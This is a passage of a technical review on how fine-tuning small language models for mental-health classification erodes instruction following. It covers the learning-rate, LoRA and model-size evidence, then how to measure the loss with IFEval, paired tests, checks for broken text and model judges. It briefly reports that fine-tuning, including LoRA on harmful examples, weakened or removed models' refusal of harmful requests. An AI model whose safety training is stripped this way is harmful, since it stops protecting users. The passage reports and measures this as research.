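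Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLSGen* and asked the model for a structured written answer as training went on. The text began to disagree with the classifier's predictions almost immediately, and after the 11th epoch the model had almost completely lost the ability to write. One answer from the 13th epoch begins "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom", and another contains fragments such as "uppy", "ção" and "terminally". These samples look a lot like the Mental-LLM output, with word fragments from unrelated contexts, some of them repeated. When the researchers added a loss on written explanations, between 97% and 100% of the model's answers were in the required format.

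Training can make a model output word fragments, but the training that Xu and colleagues describe probably would not. Their models wrote the labels as text, so the loss was still computed through the original output layer. The researchers also trained them for only three epochs.

Training may also have diverged. If the updates are too large, each one can overshoot and make the next one larger, until the weights are useless. The training loss would normally jump, and the model would then fail at its own task as well as everything else. Mental-Alpaca's good detection scores rule this out for the version Xu and colleagues tested, but not for a damaged copy saved or uploaded later.

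None of the studies of ordinary SFT described above reports a model that did well on the task it was trained on but produced word fragments on an unfamiliar one, so a loading fault is still the more likely explanation.

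## What makes the loss larger or smaller

Reported losses from ordinary SFT range from nothing measurable to about 33 percentage points. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Qwen3-8B followed instructions as well after training on 42,000 one-token labels as it had before. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores for general abilities, including instruction following, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In one of its tests, which required math answers in a set format, training raised correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the tuned model didn't keep to the format.

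Some of that range comes from the training data. Much of the rest comes from choices a developer makes before training, most of which researchers have tested separately.

### Model size

The best-known result on size is that larger models forget more. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual family that already had instruction training, in four sizes. They trained each model on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying to someone in an emotional situation, writing questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. The learning rate was 0.00002, with three epochs of training. After each task, they tested the model again and calculated how far its score had fallen:

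fall = 100 × (R₀ − R_m) / R₀

R₀ is the original score and R_m is the score after task m. The "average fall" below is the mean fall over all five stages, so it is usually smaller than the fall after the last stage.

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU, start and end | Average fall | Reading tests, start and end | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.19 → 23.84 | 9.54% | 36.77 → 27.28 | 18.04% |
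| 1.7 billion | 28.72 → 24.52 | 10.72% | 42.65 → 30.09 | 24.29% |
| 3 billion | 30.04 → 24.29 | 14.63% | 48.29 → 31.38 | 27.56% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.08 → 25.61 | 18.37% | 48.79 → 33.05 | 26.75% |

The MMLU pattern is mostly a floor effect, as Luo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Guessing earns 25 on MMLU, and every model ended near that level. The smallest started only two points above it, so its score had almost no room to fall. On the reading questions, which also have four options, the pattern reverses if we count only points above guessing. The largest model kept about 8 of its 24 points, or a third, while the smallest kept about 2 of 12, or a fifth. The largest model also finished with the highest score on both tests.

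Newer experiments suggest that model family matters more than size within this range. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, which are nominally the same size, on the same medical data. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered Qwen's general score by 24 points and Gemma's by 41. Which model loses more can also depend on the test. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B lost more than twice as much instruction following as Qwen3-4B after the same training, but Qwen lost five times as much as Llama on MMLU.

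*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) suggests that larger models forget more, mainly because they fit the new data better. This is plausible, but inferred from experiments on a single 7-billion-parameter model. The paper also cites earlier work in which LoRA training on harmful examples removed the safety training of Llama 2 70B Chat, so even a model ten times larger can lose a trained behaviour.

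None of these experiments shows that being small causes the loss. "Small" mostly describes the models that mental-health teams can afford to train and run privately. Size may matter indirectly, because very small models often follow instructions poorly before fine-tuning, so even a modest loss could make them unusable.

Architecture may also affect the size of the loss. Luo and colleagues compared BLOOMZ with mT0, which processes the prompt in one part of the network and generates the answer in another. At about 1 billion weights, forgetting was similar in both models. At 3 to 4 billion, mT0's MMLU score fell by an average of 20.15%, compared with 14.63% for BLOOMZ. Mental-FLAN-T5 has the same two-part design as mT0, so it might be somewhat more vulnerable to forgetting than Mental-Alpaca, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

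### Learning rate

The learning rate has the largest and most consistent effect of any setting here. Lin and colleagues trained three chat models on MedCalc, which has 10,100 patient notes, each paired with a request for a calculation, such as a stroke-risk score, and an answer that includes worked reasoning. They kept the version of each model that did best on the medical test, as a developer normally would, and measured its average score on IFEval and tests of school mathematics and programming.

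| Model | Medical score, rate 0.000001 | Medical score, rate 0.000005 | General score, rate 0.000001 | General score, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The higher rate raised the medical test score by 2.4 points but lowered the general abilities score by 31. That would be a bad result for nearly any application, but a developer who looked only at the medical score would have chosen the higher rate. The general score combines three abilities, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was in instruction following.

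Lin and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the damage:

damage ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Δ is the improvement the developer wants on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. For a fixed improvement, smaller steps shrink the second term. The first term remains however small the steps are, which fits their observation that a low rate doesn't always remove the loss. (A bound only limits the worst case, so it doesn't predict the damage in a particular run.)

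In the same analysis, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of improbable tokens in a typical training answer. If an explanation contains 25 such tokens and a bare label contains one, training on the labels could safely use steps five times as large. This matched an experiment on shopping searches, where the model classified how well a product fitted a query. The higher learning rate did more damage when the answers contained reasoning, but both rates gave about the same balance between the new task and general abilities when the answers contained only the label.

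Prashant and colleagues disagree that a low learning rate has almost no drawback. They trained models on 4,000 questions and answers to teach them facts about 200 invented authors, and tried several learning rates. For ordinary training, they kept the version that learned the facts best. For the low-rate version, they used the highest rate that kept the average drop in general test scores under two points.

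| Model and training | Accuracy on new facts | Change in IFEval | Change in MMLU | Average change, four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.4 | −19.6 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, low rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoRA | 82.3% | −9.1 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 83.3% | −21.7 | −3.6 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, low rate | 69.5% | −6.2 | +0.9 | −1.4 |
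| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 82.0% | −15.7 | −3.8 | −5.3 |

Before training, the models scored 53.5% and 52.8% on the new facts. The low rate therefore protected instruction following but gave up about half of the learning. (The Llama model was presumably the chat version. Another method in the same comparison lowered its IFEval score by 50 points, so it must have started at 50 or above.)

The difference in data probably explains the disagreement. Lin and colleagues found that their models already gave most tokens in the medical answers a probability close to 1, so training had relatively little to change. A model cannot infer an invented author's birthplace, so it has to memorise it, which takes larger changes to the weights. Recognising distress in a Reddit post seems closer to the medical task, since the model can already interpret the language and mainly has to learn which posts the annotators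 counted as distress. A low learning rate should therefore reduce accuracy on mental-health labels only slightly, but none of these experiments used such data.

Prashant and colleagues also derive a bound on the damage from each update. Its main term is proportional to η√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the current loss. The bound allows about one and a half times as much damage from a batch with a loss of 1.61, the starting value in the earlier yes-or-no example, as from a batch with a loss of 0.69. By this bound, the first updates could do the most damage, because the loss is highest before the model has learned the format of the answers.

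### Updates and epochs

More training generally means more forgetting. Kalajdzievski measured this with Llama 2 7B Chat, using a definition of forgetting that doesn't depend on correct answers:

F = −(1/n) Σ log p(ŷ_t | y_<t)

Here ŷ_t is the token the original model predicts at position t in a passage, p is the probability the tuned model gives that token, and n is the number of positions. The passages came from Wikipedia. F rises whenever the tuned model moves away from the original's predictions, even if its new predictions are better.

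A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when fine-tuning changes many of its answers. After 200 updates on general instruction data, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of the questions. Accuracy barely changed because the model corrected nearly as many of the original's wrong answers as it lost right ones.

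Kalajdzievski trained the model for 260 updates of 32 examples each, once on the instruction data and once on recent news articles, with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. Forgetting followed the training loss L closely:

- instruction data: F ≈ 2.05 − 1.73 L
- news articles: F ≈ 3.13 − 1.06 L

Each 0.1 by which the loss fell came with a rise in F of about 0.17 for the instruction data and 0.11 for the news. These lines explain about 95% and 97% of the variation. A more detailed fit uses the number of trained weights P and the number of updates N:

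F = K − C × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Forgetting rises with both P and N, but more and more slowly. On the instruction data, α is about 0.035 and β is about 0.147, so doubling the number of trained weights shrinks its term by 2.4%, and doubling the number of updates shrinks its term by about 10%.

Even the rank-8 version, which forgot the least, lost some trained behaviour. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 24 after training on news and 16 after training on instruction data. Instruction data preserved science accuracy better than news did but weakened refusals more, perhaps because it taught the model to comply.

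Kalajdzievski's conclusion that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids forgetting for a given level of performance on the new data now looks too pessimistic. The experiments varied the rank and the number of updates but apparently not the learning rate, and Lin and colleagues got very different general scores from models with similar medical scores. The fitted law also comes from LoRA runs on one chat model. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), which studies full fine-tuning, lists the use of a chat model as a key difference between the two studies.

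Training repeatedly on the same examples can cause further forgetting even after it stops improving the target skill. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained the Llama 2 7B base model on mathematics problems for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. With full fine-tuning, its score on school mathematics was 64.1% after two epochs and peaked at 64.2% after four, while forgetting tended to get worse with longer training.

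### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Much of LoRA's reputation for protecting a model's existing abilities comes from work by Biderman and colleagues. They tested LoRA and full fine-tuning at a range of learning rates, then compared the models on new skills and on their average score across HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC, where a higher score means less forgetting.

LoRA's protection against forgetting was clearest for programming. After training on instruction data for code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4 on the general average, while the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9. LoRA's usual ranks also learned less. After four epochs, rank 16 solved 35.8% of a set of Python problems and rank 64 solved 41.7%, while full fine-tuning solved 49.7% at its best. At rank 256, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning on the Python problems and still forgot less.

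LoRA had almost no advantage over full fine-tuning for mathematics. After 16 epochs, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 56.7 on the general average and the fully tuned model scored 55.9. Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning the better compromise in this case. They didn't test instruction following, and they started from a base model, which had little instruction-following ability to lose.

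*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, so LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. The advantage disappeared when the learning rate was too high. In tests on RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, LoRA at high rates forgot more than full fine-tuning.

Later work suggests that LoRA protects less against forgetting than it first appeared to. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA training substantially lowered performance on the model's earlier tasks, and that adding a penalty on weight changes recovered about four points. The comparison by Prashant and colleagues is more relevant here because it includes IFEval and LoRA learned the new facts almost as well as full fine-tuning. Llama's loss of instruction following was 21.7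 points with full fine-tuning and 15.7 with LoRA, but Qwen's fell only from 9.4 to 9.1. On Winogrande, Qwen lost 6.9 points with LoRA and 2.0 with full fine-tuning.

The LoRA results from Lin and colleagues look different but are hard to use. Their LoRA models averaged only 18.1 on the medical test at the lower learning rate and 26.6 at the higher one, about a third and a half, respectively, of what full fine-tuning achieved. LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate (Prashant and colleagues tried nothing below 0.0002), so these models had probably barely trained. Gemma's general score with LoRA was also 12.41 at both rates, even though its medical score changed a lot. A fault in generating or scoring the answers seems a more likely explanation for the identical scores than forgetting.

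LoRA therefore probably reduces the loss a little in most cases, but a developer can't assume that a model fine-tuned with LoRA still follows instructions. Wu and colleagues also saw Llama 3's arithmetic scores fall sharply with LoRA.

### Length of pretraining

Recent small models are pretrained on far more text than older ones, which makes them more capable but may also make them more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining after each had been instruction-tuned. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, apparently because of the extra pretraining.

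Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They attribute it to the model becoming steadily more sensitive during pretraining to any change in its weights, including changes unrelated to fine-tuning. If so, the same update would do more damage to a model pretrained for longer.

It is unclear how many current models long pretraining affects in this way. OLMo-1B had seen about 2,300 tokens per weight at the earlier point in pretraining and 3,000 at the later one. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, saw about 840. If the effect depends on tokens per weight, it would mainly concern the smallest models, which are the most likely to run on a phone. The measured effect is also small compared with the 31 points that Lin and colleagues attribute to the learning rate. Long pretraining doesn't make damage inevitable, since label training left Qwen3-8B unharmed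 despite its very large pretraining corpus.

### Base model or chat model

A base model has little instruction following to lose, so it is more useful to compare how well it keeps its other abilities. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and Alpaca 7B on the same five writing tasks, using a learning rate of 0.00002 and three epochs for both. The two models differ only in Alpaca's earlier instruction training.

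| Test | LLaMA 7B, start and end | Alpaca 7B, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.27 → 24.05 | 39.29 → 29.88 |
| Reasoning | 58.73 → 40.38 | 60.11 → 53.68 |
| Reading | 41.36 → 27.62 | 44.47 → 37.61 |

LLaMA lost two to three times as many points on reasoning and reading, and its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Much of its loss came during the first of the five tasks. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that general instruction training protects a model during later fine-tuning.

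A simpler reason may be that every training prompt opened with the standard wording Stanford had used to train Alpaca. Alpaca already knew how to respond to that wording, but LLaMA had to learn it along with the first task. LLaMA's training loss would therefore have been higher at the start, and the bound from Prashant and colleagues allows more damage per update when the loss is higher. If so, a chat model is safer only if the new training uses that model's chat template.

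The other pair of models in the study showed the opposite result, with the instruction-trained BLOOMZ falling further than its base model, BLOOM, on all three groups of tests. But BLOOMZ started higher and still finished about one to two points higher on all three. Similarly, the version of MentaLLaMA built on Llama 2 Chat wrote better explanations than the one built on the base model. A chat model therefore looks like the better starting point, even when it loses more during fine-tuning.

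### What Mental-Alpaca's settings predict

Mental-Alpaca's developers made some choices that increase forgetting and others that limit it.

| Setting | Mental-Alpaca | Likely effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | Larger |
| Epochs | 3, over 10,838 examples | Moderate |
| Weights trained | Apparently all | Somewhat larger |
| Training answers | Labels only | Smaller changes to the weights, but a strong pull towards one format |
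| Starting model | Alpaca 7B | Smaller than from LLaMA 7B |

Luo and colleagues' Alpaca run is the closest match to Mental-Alpaca. It used the same starting model, learning rate and number of epochs, and it lost between 6 and 9 points on the three groups of tests. But their model saw about nine times as many examples as Mental-Alpaca did, even if the 100,000 examples they mention cover all five tasks together. This suggests that Mental-Alpaca lost a few points on tests like MMLU, with 6 to 9 as a rough upper estimate.

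The medical experiment suggests the loss could be worse. Mental-Alpaca's learning rate was four times the rate that cut general scores from 69 to 38 in that experiment, and the two datasets have almost the same number of examples. But the medical answers contained long passages of reasoning, and Lin and colleagues found that label-only training tolerates higher rates, though they don't report how much higher. Their models were also much better than Alpaca at mathematics and programming, so their scores had more room to drop.

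Kalajdzievski's law can't give a figure for Mental-Alpaca's forgetting, because it comes from LoRA runs of 260 updates. Mental-Alpaca's training changed far more weights and, if its batches also held 32 examples, took about 1,000 updates. However, Kalajdzievski found that the linear relationship between training loss and forgetting tends to underestimate forgetting outside the conditions it was fitted to.

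Instruction following could have declined much more than these scores suggest, given how quickly the model that Wang and colleagues trained came to answer with labels. With these settings, it would not be surprising if a model's MMLU score fell only slightly while it almost completely lost the ability to give reasons. Xu and colleagues reported such a loss of the ability to give reasons.

Fine-tuning on mental-health data is very unlikely to make a small model produce scrambled text. In the closest comparison, the most damaged model, LLaMA 7B, scored no better than guessing on MMLU after training at Mental-Alpaca's learning rate. At that point it could still write headlines. Its score for matching the words of the reference headlines was 33.80, slightly above the 32.42 it had before any of the training.

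## Measuring the loss before and after training

Scores on tests like MMLU are a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions, so a developer has to measure this directly. This requires a regression test, in which the developer runs the same test on the model before and after a change.

The comparison is only fair if nothing differs except the training. Both models should get the same prompts, including the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), and the same decoding settings, meaning the rule for picking each token and the maximum reply length. Always picking the highest-scoring token is the simplest rule, because it removes most of the randomness. Each model should also get the chat template it was trained with, which is normally the same for both unless the developer fine-tuned with different markers. If users will run a version compressed to 4 bits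 per weight, the developer should compress both models before testing.

A small change to a prompt can have a large effect that is mistaken for an effect of training. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, Llama 3 8B rated the severity of depression in 1,000 posts using four versions of the same prompt. It gave 137 unusable answers with the first version and 7 with the last, which presented the scale as a list, gave instructions for unclear posts and repeated the request for a short answer. A developer who fine-tuned the model and revised the prompt at the same time could easily have attributed that improvement to the training.

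The same evaluation also ran each model five times with identical settings. Most models' accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but Mixtral 8x22B's had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Running the original model twice is therefore worthwhile, because the prompts whose results differ between the two runs show how much change to expect without training.

### IFEval

The usual test of instruction following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, limited to instructions that a short program can check. There are 25 types, including:

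- writing at least, around or at most a given number of words
- including certain words or avoiding them
- writing an exact number of bullet points
- putting the whole answer in JSON, a format that other software can read
- using no commas
- ending with an exact phrase
- answering in a particular language

Zhou and colleagues attached one to three of these instructions to ordinary requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The result was 541 prompts.

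Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, it also checks seven edited versions, which cover every combination of deleting the first line, deleting the last line and removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text. The reply passes if any version passes. In an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a reply that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. Loose scoring can also pass replies that break the instruction, since a reply that exceeds a word limit may fit once its first line is deleted. Strict scoring is the better choice if other software will read the model's output, because an added opening line could stop that software from working.

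IFEval accuracy can count either prompts or instructions. Suppose one prompt asks for three bullet points, fewer than 60 words and no commas, and another asks only for lower-case letters. A model that breaks only the comma rule follows three of the four instructions, so its instruction-level accuracy is 75%. It fully satisfies only one of the two prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 50%.

The choice of score matters when comparing published results. GPT-4's answers in 2023 earned 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy. The 8.5-point gap is about as large as some of the fine-tuning losses described above. Papers also report different scores. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* uses strict prompt-level accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores.

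IFEval's programs check the form of a reply but little of its content. A page of word fragments could satisfy a request for 300 words without commas, so a completely broken model might still score above zero. To prevent this, *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, gives zero to any reply that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever other instructions it follows. Developers can add the same rule to their own tests. Those working in other languages also have to adapt the prompts. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), for example, translated IFEval into Finnish and dropped the 31 prompts that require a reply in a language other than English.

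### Harder tests

Many models now do well on IFEval, partly because their developers train on the same kinds of instruction. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new types of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question. In its multi-turn version, the model receives a request and an answer, then must rewrite the answer to meet a new constraint.

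In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test models on longer conversations in which the user adds constraints at different points and the model's final reply has to satisfy all of them. They kept only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task was possible.

| Test | Prompts | Constraints per prompt | User turns | Score of a small open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
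| IFEval | 541 | 1 to 3 | 1 | Tülu 3 8B: 82.4% |
| IFBench | 300 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | Tülu 3 8B: 28.9% |
| ComplexIF, format constraints | 1,245 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 10 | Qwen3.5 4B: 14.8%; Qwen3.5 9B: 16.0% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 9B reached 28.0% on ComplexIF, but the Qwen3.5 models wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per reply instead of about 700, which would be slow on a phone. Large models also scored low, and the best of the 14 tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%.

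The number of constraints mattered more than the length of the conversation. The average model passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. But models followed constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. For a mental-health assistant, a system prompt with many rules may therefore be a bigger problem than a ten-message conversation.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduced LIFT-Bench, a test of document writing that comes closer to a structured clinical report. Each section of a document has its own requirements for content and form. On short documents, the average score of GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, fell from 0.71 with few requirements per section to 0.47 with the most. The average score of the much stronger GPT-5.5 fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

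A harder test can be worse for detecting regression, because a low starting score limits how far the score can fall. Qwen3.5 4B passes 14.8% of the ComplexIF tasks, so it can't lose more than 14.8 points, however badly fine-tuning damages it. Small models start with much higher scores on IFEval, so it can show larger losses. But the original model may have been trained on the exact types of instruction in IFEval, so running IFBench as well helps show whether a loss extends to unfamiliar ones.

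### Why MMLU can miss the failure

MMLU scoring often ignores the written answer and uses whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, as Hugging Face describes for the original MMLU code. Suppose a model trained on mental-health labels assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.97, B a probability of 0.015 and each of the other letters 0.005. If B is correct, the model's answer is scored as correct, even though a user who asked the question would see "Yes".

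Making the model write its answer may not reveal a loss of instruction following, because the model can copy the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Even LLaMA 65B, a base model that was not tuned to follow instructions, scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter and 63.6% when the software compared letter probabilities.

A third program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text, and gave the same model 48.8%. That program put LLaMA 65B about 4 points behind another model, Falcon 40B, while the program that required a written letter put it almost 7 points ahead. A developer who compared a tuned model's score from one program with the original's published score from another could find an apparent loss of 15 points that training didn't cause. Developers have to score both models with the same version of the same code. They can't rely on the Open LLM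 Leaderboard to do this for new models. It had included IFEval since June 2024, but Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as an archived project.

MMLU can reveal format failures if the tester removes the worked examples and accepts only the exact answer requested. Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models this way in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, changing only the labels on the options. Phi-3 3.8B could clearly answer many of the questions, since it scored 64.4% when it had to reply with a number, but it scored only 0.03% when it had to reply with a letter.

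Knowledge and format are easier to interpret as separate scores. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, use a calculation that amounts to

A = S / F

where F is the share of replies in the requested format, S is the share that are both in that format and correct, and A is an estimate of how often the model knows the answer. Suppose the original model answers 1,000 questions, with 950 replies in the right format and 665 of those correct. F is 95%, S is 66.5% and A is 70%. After fine-tuning, 500 replies are in the right format and 350 of them are correct, so F is 50%, S is 35% and A is still 70%. The overall score has almost halved, but the evidence points to a loss of format rather than knowledge.

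The estimate assumes that the model would be right as often on the questions it answered in the wrong format as on those it answered in the right one. This is hard to believe when F is very low, and the estimate can't be calculated when F is zero. The correction also doesn't remove every effect of format. After correction, Mistral 7B scored 58.7% when it had to give an option's letter and only 4.2% when it had to give the option's text.

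### Counting losses and gains

Suppose the original model passes 400 of IFEval's 541 prompts and the tuned model passes 340. Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can match up the results:

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 310 | 90 | 400 |
| Original fails | 30 | 111 | 141 |
| Total | 340 | 201 | 541 |

If b is the number of passes lost, c is the number gained and n is the number of prompts, the fall is

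d = (b − c) / n = (90 − 30) / 541 = 11.1 points

and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from using a limited sample of prompts, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(120 − 6.65) / 541 = 1.97 points

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 7.2 to 14.9 points. This loss is much too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. If gains and losses had been equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 30 would occur less than once in ten million tries.

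Matching the prompts makes the estimate more precise. If the developer treated 400 and 340 as results from two unrelated sets of prompts, the interval would be wider, from 5.6 to 16.6. Matching also shows that the model now fails 90 of the 400 prompts it used to pass, or more than one in five. The totals hide some of this damage because they include 30 new passes, which don't help a user who relied on one of those 90. Reading the 90 failed replies is probably the developer's most useful next step, since they may all share one simple fault, such as containing only the word "Yes".

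Small tests can easily miss a real loss. If a model fails 11 of 100 prompts that it passed before training, and passes 6 that it failed before, its score falls by 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 13. A developer might therefore report "no significant difference" for a model whose true loss was 13 points. The interval also covers only one training run, and a second run on the same data might do more or less harm.

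### A test built from the product's own instructions

The developer of a mental-health assistant can turn its system prompt into a test of whether the assistant still follows the rules its users depend on, which IFEval can't show. For example, the prompt might require a risk tag (LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH) on the first line, then sections headed "Summary" and "Next steps", all in the user's language and within 120 words. It might also forbid naming a diagnosis and require a referral to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, whenever the user mentions suicide or self-harm.

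| Requirement | Automatic check | What the check can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tag | First line is exactly one of the three tags | Accepts LOW for someone in danger |
| Valid structure | Both headings appear once, in order, with text below each | Accepts empty phrases |
| Crisis referral | "988" appears in replies to prompts that clinicians marked as crises | Accepts "you don't need to call 988" |
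| No diagnosis | No term from a list of disorders | Misses paraphrases; flags "I can't tell whether this is depression" |
| Language | Language detector matches the user's message | Unreliable on very short replies |
| Length | Word count is 120 or less | Word counts don't work for every language |

The checks on the tag, structure and length are reliable enough to run without human review. The other checks need a person to read at least the doubtful cases, and a clinician should read every reply to a crisis prompt.

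The prompts should include requests that the training data didn't cover. A model trained on stress labels will probably still label stress correctly, so more labelling prompts wouldn't reveal much. Changing the request while keeping the same post would reveal more: first a label, then a label with two reasons, then a three-sentence summary, then a structured report like the one in the MindGuard test. In some prompts, the user should push against the rules, for example by insisting on a diagnosis. Some crises should appear several messages into a conversation. The test also needs ordinary sad or tired messages, because otherwise a model that refers everybody to a crisis line would get full marks.

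The developer should record how often replies meet each requirement and how often they meet all of them. If 95% of replies meet each of six requirements, and failures on one are unrelated to failures on the others, only 74% of replies meet all six.

Published psychiatric evaluations show how often general models fail to follow far simpler instructions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* counted an answer as invalid if the software couldn't find exactly one usable choice in it, such as "yes", "no" or a number on the severity scale.

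| Model | Invalid answers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 33.53% |
| Mistral Large | 19.68% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52% |
| GPT-4 | 0.02% |

None of these models had been fine-tuned for the study. The original Gemma 2B gave slightly more than 30% invalid answers, so a tuned version that gave 30% would be an improvement, although it would look broken without that comparison. Size is also a poor predictor of failure, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama failed far more often than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The evaluators, Hanafi, Saad and colleagues, suspect that Llama 3.1's safety training made it refuse some questions, so a developer should count refusals separately from format errors.

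The models probably failed to follow instructions more often than the results show. The team cut off every reply after two tokens because longer explanations often contained both "yes" and "no", which the software could not interpret reliably. A reply that included an explanation, despite the instruction not to give one, could therefore still count as valid if it began with the answer. Cutting replies short is reasonable when measuring detection, but a test of instruction following has to use the full reply.

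### Catching broken text

Three cheap checks can catch replies that are no longer normal language, without a person reading all of them.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a passage, works here if the developer calculates it with the *original* model. The developer gives that model the prompt and the tuned model's reply, and calculates the perplexity of the reply alone. Word fragments should score very high. The threshold can come from the original model's own replies to the same prompts, for example the level that only 1% of them exceed. Good clinical writing may also score somewhat high because the tuned model has learned new vocabulary, so a high score is a reason to read the reply rather than an automatic failure.

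Perplexity misses endless repetition, because a sentence becomes very easy to predict after a few copies. A count of repeated phrases covers this gap:

repetition = 1 − (different four-word sequences / all four-word sequences)

A reply consisting of "The user slept badly" five times has 20 words and 17 four-word sequences, but only 4 of those sequences are different, so its repetition score is 0.76. In ordinary prose of that length, almost every sequence is different and the score is close to 0.

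The last check measures the share of replies that reach the maximum length without an end-of-answer token. A rise from 1% to 40% after training suggests a missing end token or a wrong stop setting. Both models need the same limit, set well above the length of a normal reply.

If one of these checks flags a large share of replies, the developer should go through the loading checks described earlier before blaming the training.

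### How far to trust a model judge

Programs can't reliably decide whether a reply is warm, safe or free of disguised diagnoses, so developers often give that job to another language model. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Nine language models replied to 1,000 mental-health conversations that each already had a human reply. Three people with psychiatric training and four judge models then rated all the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

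The study, which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, measured agreement between a judge and the human experts with an intraclass correlation. The version below is close to 1 if both rank the nine models in the same order with similar gaps between them, even if the judge gives higher scores overall.

| Judge | Guidance | Empathy | Safety | 95% interval for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
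| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.12 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

The judges were good at ranking models by how much practical guidance they gave, but much worse at ranking them by safety. They also usually gave higher scores than the experts, with GPT-4o rating empathy 0.82 points higher on the five-point scale.

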